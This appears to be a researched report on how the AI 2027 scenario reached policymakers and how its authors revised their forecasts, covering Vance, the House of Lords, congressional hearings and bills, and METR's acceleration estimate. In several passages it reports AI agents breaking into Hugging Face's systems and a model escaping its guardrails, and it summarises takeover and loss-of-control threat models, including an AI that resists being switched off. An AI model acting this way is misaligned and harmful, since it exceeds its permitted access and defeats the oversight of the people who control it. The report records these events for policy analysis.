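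This is a good defence of detail for people who want to score forecasts afterwards, but a much weaker one for an official who read the story in April 2025 and had to decide how seriously to take it. A range of dates beside "March 2027" would have helped both kinds of reader.

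## Who in government read AI 2027 and what they did

Vice President J. D. Vance is the most senior official who has said he read *AI 2027*. He mentioned it in an interview published seven weeks after the scenario came out. In January 2026 a member of Britain's House of Lords named it in a question to the government. American and British lawmakers spent much of that year discussing the danger the scenario describes, AI that escapes human control, but mostly cited other sources.

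### How the story spread

The *New York Times* covered the scenario on the day of publication, and Kokotajlo soon appeared on *Interesting Times*, the podcast of its columnist Ross Douthat. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for another podcast. Kokotajlo and colleagues also offered the scenario as a PDF, an audio recording and a video. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours later wrote in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that millions of people had read the scenario.

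These figures are weak evidence of how many officials read AI 2027. If the first million visitors were all American adults, of whom there are roughly 260 million, and members of Congress were no likelier than anyone else to be among them, about two of the 535 members would have visited. The true number was probably higher, since politicians follow the news and have aides who read for them, but a million visits is compatible with almost no readers in Congress.

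The AI Futures Project has run tabletop exercises with people who work in public policy, and Larsen founded a group that advises policymakers before he joined the team. Nobody has to disclose private briefings, so the scenario may have reached more government offices than the public record shows.

### Vance's interview in Rome

Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome in May 2025, and published the conversation as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). They spent most of the hour on religion, immigration and trade, and discussed AI near the end. Douthat asked how likely AI was to cause a profound economic revolution while the administration was in office, and how much Vance worried about its possible harms.

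Vance began by saying that people had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but that there were now more tellers than before, doing somewhat different jobs. He thought truck drivers might similarly get more sleep and spend more time on the last mile of a delivery. Vance was treating AI as an ordinary technology, and Douthat pointed out that this implied fairly slow change.

Vance was more worried about AI's effects outside the economy. He feared that teenagers would form relationships with chatbots designed to hold their attention, and that the world could "very soon" have no cybersecurity, leaving no bank account safe. He then volunteered that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the episode. He did not give the paper's title, but the guest was Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had just described as a prophet of AI-driven doom.

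Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and mentioned the arms race as an obstacle. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (People's Republic of China). He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the pope would.

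The hopeful reading of this exchange is that Vance took the risk of losing control seriously. Three months earlier he had told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Washington had also spent years treating new technologies as contests with China, so for a vice president to say "I don't know" about a pause was a concession. And if his objection is that China would carry on, a way to verify that China had stopped would answer it.

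On the other reading, Vance came away from the story thinking about a race with China. Much of the plot concerns a stolen model and a Chinese rival two months behind, and Alexander had rewritten the story to be exciting. A reader who remembers those parts best has a reason to speed up AI development. Kokotajlo wanted nearly the opposite, and in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded that September, he argues that a safe outcome requires urgent international coordination and transparency.

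Vance probably already feared China before he read AI 2027, because neither of its endings leaves Americans living under Chinese AI. In the race ending, a jointly designed AI kills Chinese and Americans alike, and in the slowdown ending, an American-led project keeps its lead. Douthat raised both the pause and the arms race before Vance did, so we can't tell which Vance would have picked out of the story unprompted.

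Vance's remarks about bank tellers are better evidence of his beliefs. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, more than a year before the end of the administration's term. Someone who thought this likely is unlikely to have offered the history of the cash machine as a guide. Vance probably regarded loss of control as a real possibility but did not accept the scenario's dates. Nobody outside his office can say whether he already thought so before he read it, so the interview is solid evidence that he paid attention to the scenario but very weak evidence that it changed his beliefs.

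Axios' *First look* (2026), which introduced Kokotajlo's next scenario, and 80,000 Hours both mention that Vance read AI 2027. These statements appear to come from the same remark in Rome, so they don't add to the evidence.

### What the White House did next

Two months after the interview, Vance was a guest at "Winning the AI Race", a Washington event where the administration presented its 28-page AI Action Plan. Fortune (2025) lists the hosts as a technology podcast and a coalition of legislators and investors. Jacob Helberg, one of the coalition's founders, had defended the proposal for an AI Manhattan Project the year before. Vance's attendance fits the second reading better, although a vice president would be expected to promote the government's plan whatever his private views.

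In June 2026, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* described Vance's views on AI but found it unclear how they might become policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force.

The administration became more worried about advanced AI in the spring of 2026. The documented cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced but considered too dangerous for general release. In April the White House chief of staff arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive about it, according to Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Platformer describes officials reconsidering their view that fears about AI were overstated. By June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) was describing a familiar pattern in which a lab releases a frighteningly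 powerful model and sends officials "scrambling".

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to the legislative news site Legis1, it directed three cabinet secretaries to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI systems and a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to the most advanced ones. The order came about two months after the alarm over Mythos and fourteen months after *AI 2027*, and Mythos explains the timing much better. Reading the scenario might have helped an official grasp more quickly why a model that is very good at hacking matters, but nobody involved has said that it did.

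### Three debates in the House of Lords

On 22 January 2026 Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town, a Labour peer, asked the British government how it was preparing for rapidly advancing AI. In his follow-up he referred to "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027" (Hansard, 2026). He asked how ministers were working with other countries, and whether the Lords, which had no specialist AI committee that year, could coordinate better on the subject.

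Lord Leong, replying for the government, described the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and an international network for evaluating AI. He did not discuss the scenario, and none of the seven other peers who asked questions, on matters from military procurement to small businesses, mentioned it. The exchange put the title of *AI 2027* into the parliamentary record, which barely counts as reaching the agenda. Pitkeathley's questions would have made equal sense without the reference. Pitkeathley returned to the subject in June with a question on global governance, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

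The Lords held two fuller debates on superintelligence that month. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He opened by thanking ControlAI, a campaign group, for helping him prepare his speech, according to Hansard (2026). He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, and attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an estimate that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity. As a fictional example, he used the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI prevents people from switching it off.

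On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and he too thanked ControlAI. Ten members spoke before the minister replied, and none of the eleven named *AI 2027* (Hansard, 2026). Speakers quoted Amodei, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had just said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. They also cited a survey of AI researchers and a report by the AI Security Institute. Lord Strasburger described a system that improves its own algorithms faster than people can intervene. That is the central idea of *AI 2027*, but Bostrom had already published it in 2014.

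Peers had about four minutes each, enough to quote a probability estimate or a sentence from a famous scientist. Listeners can quickly judge the authority behind either, whereas a scenario has to be retold before it persuades anyone. This may be why the Lords relied on numbers and names, even though stories are supposed to convey risk more vividly. Some speakers might have read *AI 2027* but preferred to cite a Nobel laureate, and Hansard would not show that they had read it.

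ControlAI's influence on the debates is much better documented, because the peers themselves acknowledged its help. Lord Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the group's campaign. By July the number exceeded 125, and the group was also active in the United States, Canada and Germany, reports Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

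Even so, the campaign didn't get its moratorium. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, defended the policy of regulating most AI where people use it and declined to speculate about new laws. Several peers who accepted the danger also opposed a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. Lord Markham made Vance's argument with different adversaries, saying he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first while Britain and its allies restricted themselves.

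### Congress and the year 2027

A House committee set up to study competition with China held the first congressional hearing to discuss superintelligence at length after *AI 2027*. The hearing, titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*, took place on 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after the scenario was published (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said lawmakers showed an awareness of the issue that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

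A legislator who began to talk about 2027 in the summer of 2025 may have got the date from the committee's witnesses rather than from *AI 2027*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee in written testimony that powerful AI might be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 (Clark, 2025). Anthropic did not get that date from Kokotajlo's team. The opening of *AI 2027* itself links to a news report from January 2025 in which Amodei had said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027.

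Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for safeguards on powerful AI, told the committee that America was in two races with China. One was a familiar contest for commercial advantage, and the other was a race towards superintelligence, which Beall (2025) called unprecedented. Representative Jill Tokuda cited this testimony when she described superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats the country faced.

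The members drew both conclusions that people have drawn from Vance's interview. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced an AGI Safety Act and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe. At the same hearing, he warned that China was making an "all-out push to dominate AGI", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. He could have held both views without having read a scenario that combines them.

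### The alarm of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Within about a week, Senator Maria Cantwell raised the break-in at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, and two House members proposed a law in response. But Congress as a whole did not become alarmed until September.

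On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, posted a warning that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

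Solender credits Coxon with starting the frenzy and does not mention *AI 2027*. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) also calls the resignation the latest catalyst. There was other news that week. OpenAI had recently released its internal investigation of the break-in, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry in response. Hawley called the company's handling of the test reckless in a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman. He also cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Again, a politician used a probability estimate to convey the danger, this time one from people inside the industry.

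Coxon's warning had some advantages over a scenario. He had made a personal sacrifice to give it, his former colleagues confirmed it within days, and the break-in had actually happened. In *AI 2027*, too, the government sets up its oversight committee only after a whistleblower's leak. *AI 2027* evidently assumes that inside information would move politicians more than forecasts would, and the events of September 2026 bear this out.

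A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring lawmakers such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency. The House had four more days in session before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

### Kokotajlo's testimony

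On 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. The five witnesses included Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The hearing's title, *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks* (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2026), came from the July break-in, which was also the subject of most of the discussion.

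Kokotajlo did not mention *AI 2027* in his five-minute opening statement. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI employee who had forecast the future of AI there, and as the leader of a small research nonprofit. He estimated a chance of about 50% that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028. His main example was the swarm of roughly a thousand agents that attacked Hugging Face. He said companies that automated their research would run swarms hundreds of times larger. That is about the size of the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, so listeners who knew the scenario could have recognized part of it.

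In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) made two recommendations, the first of which was much greater transparency. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and given it six days on the premises. Kokotajlo compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate one death while refusing to answer questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

The second proposal was to move computing power away from the race to automate AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. The rest could go to serving customers or to safety research.

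A cut from 50% to 10% is fivefold. Suppose that a company's total computing power grows by a factor of $10^{0.5}$ a year, or roughly threefold, which was Aschenbrenner's estimate for the training of leading models. The time it takes to make up for the cut is then

$$\frac{\log_{10} 5}{0.5} \approx 1.4 \text{ years.}$$

The company would regain its earlier computing power for research after about 17 months. That is a considerable delay, but a single cut would not slow later growth. How much it would slow research in the meantime depends on how badly researchers need chips. Critics of *AI 2027* argued that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold research back even if AI wrote all the code. If they are right, this proposal would be especially effective.

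Little of the proposal comes from the scenario's plot, either. Kokotajlo asked the Senate to shift computing power away from AI research, whereas in the slowdown ending the president concentrates it in the leading company.

The senators' replies resembled Vance's answer in Rome sixteen months earlier. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego questioned the premise, asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. *AI 2027* gives a possible answer, since its Chinese leaders race because they fear falling behind. However, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) does not report anyone mentioning the scenario.

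AI 2027 may still have helped Kokotajlo get the invitation, because it had made him the best-known forecaster of AI takeover. But the subcommittee was investigating OpenAI, and he had also publicly criticised the company in 2024, before he published the scenario. If the scenario did earn him the seat, it affected the agenda through his reputation, whether or not the senators had read it.

### The bills

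Four proposals came up repeatedly in Congress between July and the end of September 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Link to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a model that endangers lives or the economy | Lieu cited a model that had "gone rogue" |
| Liability bill | Sen. Josh Hawley | Make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment | Hawley announced it the day before the hearing on AI hacking |
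| Testing bill | Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control | Blumenthal urged support for it at the hearing |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | Pause advanced AI and outlaw superintelligence | Sanders promised it in the week of Coxon's post |

In the public statements quoted here, the sponsors give the July break-in, other hacking incidents or the insiders' warnings as their reasons, and none cites *AI 2027*. In a news report republished by his office, for example, Ted Lieu called his bill urgent, common-sense legislation in response to a model that had escaped its guardrails. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's argument, based on ordinary product law, that a company should pay for the damage if it recklessly makes a harmful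 product.

An unusual detail that appeared first in the scenario and then in a bill would be better evidence about the scenario's influence than a sponsor's silence, but there is no obvious candidate. The scenario's more distinctive policies include a joint oversight committee of officials and company executives, and the forced transfer of computing power to one company. Neither is among the proposals' reported provisions. Off switches, liability and safety testing were familiar ideas long before 2025.

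Lieu and Moran proposed the Kill Switch Act so soon after the break-in that they had probably begun work on it earlier, so the break-in can't be the whole explanation for it either. Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents the month before. He also sat on the House committee that heard Beall testify in June 2025. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi singled out Moran's question about strategy at that hearing as a good one. According to Lieu's office, Beall's organisation, the AI Policy Network, was one of two advocacy groups that backed the Kill Switch Act when it appeared. This doesn't prove that Beall persuaded Moran, but the evidence connecting Beall to the Act is more complete than any connecting *AI 2027* to a bill.

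AI companies were also lobbying. OpenAI told Roll Call it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. The day before the hearing, Trump and Speaker Johnson met industry executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stayed close to the president's position that America must keep ahead of China. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban in September, and it had not become law by early December.

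*AI 2027* may have had some indirect effect on these decisions. Axios says it drew a lot of attention from AI researchers, and warnings from AI researchers alarmed Congress in September. The idea that companies might soon hand AI research over to AI has also spread well beyond the people who first worried about it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has called for a joint select committee of Congress to deal with that danger. But people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been discussing automated research for years and could see it beginning at their own companies. Neither Coxon nor the colleagues who supported him are on record crediting the scenario.

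## How the AI 2027 authors revised their dates in 2025 and 2026

After publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025, and newspapers reported the change as a delayed doomsday. In 2026 they moved the dates earlier again. By November the team thought that AI would probably surpass people at AI research before the end of 2027, much as it does in the story.

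The milestones changed along with the dates, so the forecasts are easy to misread. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the original forecast's superhuman coder. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

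| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026, using the December 2025 model | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026, using the December 2025 model | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
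| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% chance before 2028 (team's range) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (team's range) |

The entries before November 2026 are medians. Since August 2026, the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the team had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI development, so part of the change between April and August may come from the new assumption.

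### The delay in the newspapers

Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the original timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He later moved it to 2035 based on early results from a new model. If we treat a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as AI Futures Project does, Kokotajlo's median moved back about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's about three and a half. Both had made much bigger changes before; Lifland's median, for example, was 2060 in 2021.

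Newspapers reported a longer delay. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the team had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. That is more than six years later than in the scenario. The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, but it compared that guess with the new model's output, and the model's website displayed Lifland's settings by default, not Kokotajlo's. AI Futures Project made the same complaints about three other newspapers and the *Guardian*, which had run an article under almost the same headline. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

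The most likely year for AGI hardly moved. In early 2026 Lifland told AXRP that his and Kokotajlo's modal years were still around 2028 or 2029. He also said Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so an official who had started preparing for that possibility in April 2025 had little reason to stop.

Others also moved their dates back. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Irish Examiner that many people had done so over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were.

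### Marcus, Krishnan and national policy

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had dismissed the scenario as fiction when it came out, and he took Kokotajlo's later dates as confirmation. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around an idea that sound analysis had never supported. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt that he had been "sold a bill of goods".

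If Marcus describes the reaction correctly, a second official in the Trump White House had paid attention to the scenario. Krishnan's own view of the forecast is less clear. He might have felt cheated by the revision because he had accepted the 2027 date, or because he had always doubted it and resented its effect on colleagues. Either way, the postponement gave officials who disliked the forecast a reason to dismiss it.

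Marcus's claim about national policy is much harder to support. He argued that the White House took its cues from podcasts that had welcomed *AI 2027* and refused to let him reply, and that many of the scenario's talking points had reached Washington. He didn't name a policy that would have been different without the scenario. Vance had read it and still compared AI to the cash machine, and the administration's enthusiasm for building AI quickly was close to the opposite of what Kokotajlo wanted. The heads of AI companies were also predicting powerful AI within a few years, and they contributed far more to the investment boom that worried Marcus.

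Marcus also overstated the revision. He counted Kokotajlo as now agreeing that AGI probably would not arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo's new median was about 2030. Marcus himself said flatly that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term.

### Grading the 2025 predictions

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first part of the story with events. For each measurable prediction, it estimated a pace-of-progress multiplier, which is 1 if reality kept up with the story and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For example, valuations of $500 billion appear in the story in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion at publication, was worth $500 billion by October, after about six months, so the multiplier for that prediction would be roughly a third.

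Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the multipliers by category and got an overall pace of between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as about 65%. Without the categories, the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this ungrouped approach a worse indicator. Grouping prevents a subject with many predictions from dominating the average, but the choice of method changes the result by ten or twenty points, which is a reason not to take 65% too literally. In July 2026, with more data, they revised the figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

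To turn a pace into a date, divide the time an event takes in the story by the multiplier. The takeoff in *AI 2027* occupies roughly the whole of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51$$

months after April 2025, or from December 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75% it would begin around August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after adjusting the 65% figure for this they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

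This method assumes that the whole scenario unfolds at one pace. But most of the dramatic change in *AI 2027* comes from AI speeding up its own development, which had barely begun in the part that could be graded. A forecaster could therefore predict 2025 exactly and still be wrong about whether the takeoff happens.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that general-purpose agents would struggle to find users while the use of coding agents grew quickly. The predictions in the mid-2026 chapter were less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects,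 and the labs' security was weaker than OpenBrain's. The largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though the team suspected that it had chosen a poor survey to measure this.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Progress on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This is a serious objection because the scenario's events depend on uplift. One of the graders replied that company revenue, a better sign of real usefulness than a benchmark, had since overtaken the prediction. The team had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the scenario had started from too high a figure.

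### Earlier dates in April and August

By April 2026 the team had reversed much of the previous year's delay. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than the team expected. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut his estimate of the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one year. At a constant four-month doubling time, that cut accounts for about six months of the total shift of roughly a year and a half towards an earlier date.

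In August they added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Write $u$ for today's uplift and $u^*$ for the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and suppose that $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months. The wait is then

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}.$$

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as $u = 2$, $u^* = 20$ and $d = 5$. These imply a wait of 21 months, until May 2028.

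The starting uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift as low as 1.04, but METR considered this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 implies a wait of 44 months, and an uplift of 4 implies a wait of 13 months.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that this method gave similar dates to the older one, which was based on task length, and to a third based on company revenue. He put his median for an automated coder at November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecasting work, had a median of January 2029. All three used the same model, but their medians differed by more than two years, and they disagreed by decades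 about how late the milestone might come.

### METR's estimate and the November reversal

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. A small METR team had spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025.

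The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

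Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. We can get about the same figure by taking 80% of the increase in the index's growth rate:

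$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7.$$

They concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In February, it had been the measure furthest behind that schedule.

The five-month figure depends on how one converts between the two measures. The scenario's multipliers cover only algorithms, which supply about half of AI progress, so an overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4. OpenBrain passes that level in the autumn of 2026, which would put reality roughly on schedule. But this simple conversion leaves out diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help from AI just to keep up the new pace. Allowing for this would put reality further along in the scenario. On the other hand, METR's estimate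 of 1.4 from all companies' models would imply an AI-driven pace of only about 1.3, which the simple conversion places months behind the scenario.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, also explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from better algorithms, which must improve about two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Allowing for diminishing returns, Cotra estimates a speed-up of around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

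The team's model had not predicted any of this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. The team now used several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing which experiments to run) gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. The model gave later dates when they also required the runs to show a slower pace in May.

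Most of these methods pointed to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own staff. The team said it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

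### Reactions to the reversal

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He considered a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or fails if the crucial events come later. The METR report surprised him less than it did others because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months.

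Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay had described a gradual loss of control, went further than the AI 2027 team. According to Mowshowitz, he said that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let legislators see the redacted evidence that much of the new forecast relies on.

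Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, replied more sceptically in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli argues that evidence about automated AI research reveals little about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. METR did not study that step, which is where people with longer timelines have usually expected the delay to come, for instance because data about other kinds of work is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training, probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration, which would make AI's own contribution smaller than the team assumed.

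Tadepalli's first argument does little to weaken the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher, but it is a good reason to doubt the 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. The second argument applies to both forecasts.

### The year in the title

Lifland told AXRP that the response to *AI 2027* was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that the name was one reason so many readers focused on the timeline. He thought this was good on balance, because many people came to believe that powerful AI could arrive quickly. But some readers fixated on the exact year, or were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median estimate. He was also disappointed that few people wrote high-quality alternative scenarios despite the attention.

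Lifland and Kokotajlo needed the dates in the story, but not the year in the title, to calculate a pace of progress.

The title *AI 2027* probably did officials more harm than good after the first few months. It made it easy to treat a later median date as a refutation, as Marcus did, and anyone who stopped paying attention in January 2026 would have been poorly prepared by November.

The team took the same risk in November when it subtitled a post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Its forecasts still leave a substantial chance that 2027 ends without AGI, in which case newspapers could report a second postponement.

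## AI as Normal Technology and its competition with fast-takeoff scenarios

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay became the main rival to *AI 2027*. They argue that AI will change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, and they expect the change to take decades. They give hardly any dates, so newspapers have had no postponed predictions to report.

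Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

### Invention, application and adoption

Forecasts of a fast takeoff concentrate on the invention of new AI methods, such as large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies must then turn these methods into products, people and firms must decide to use them, and industries must reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not change the economy suddenly.

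One limit is the harm mistakes can cause. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a car practising on real roads can kill someone. Another example is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

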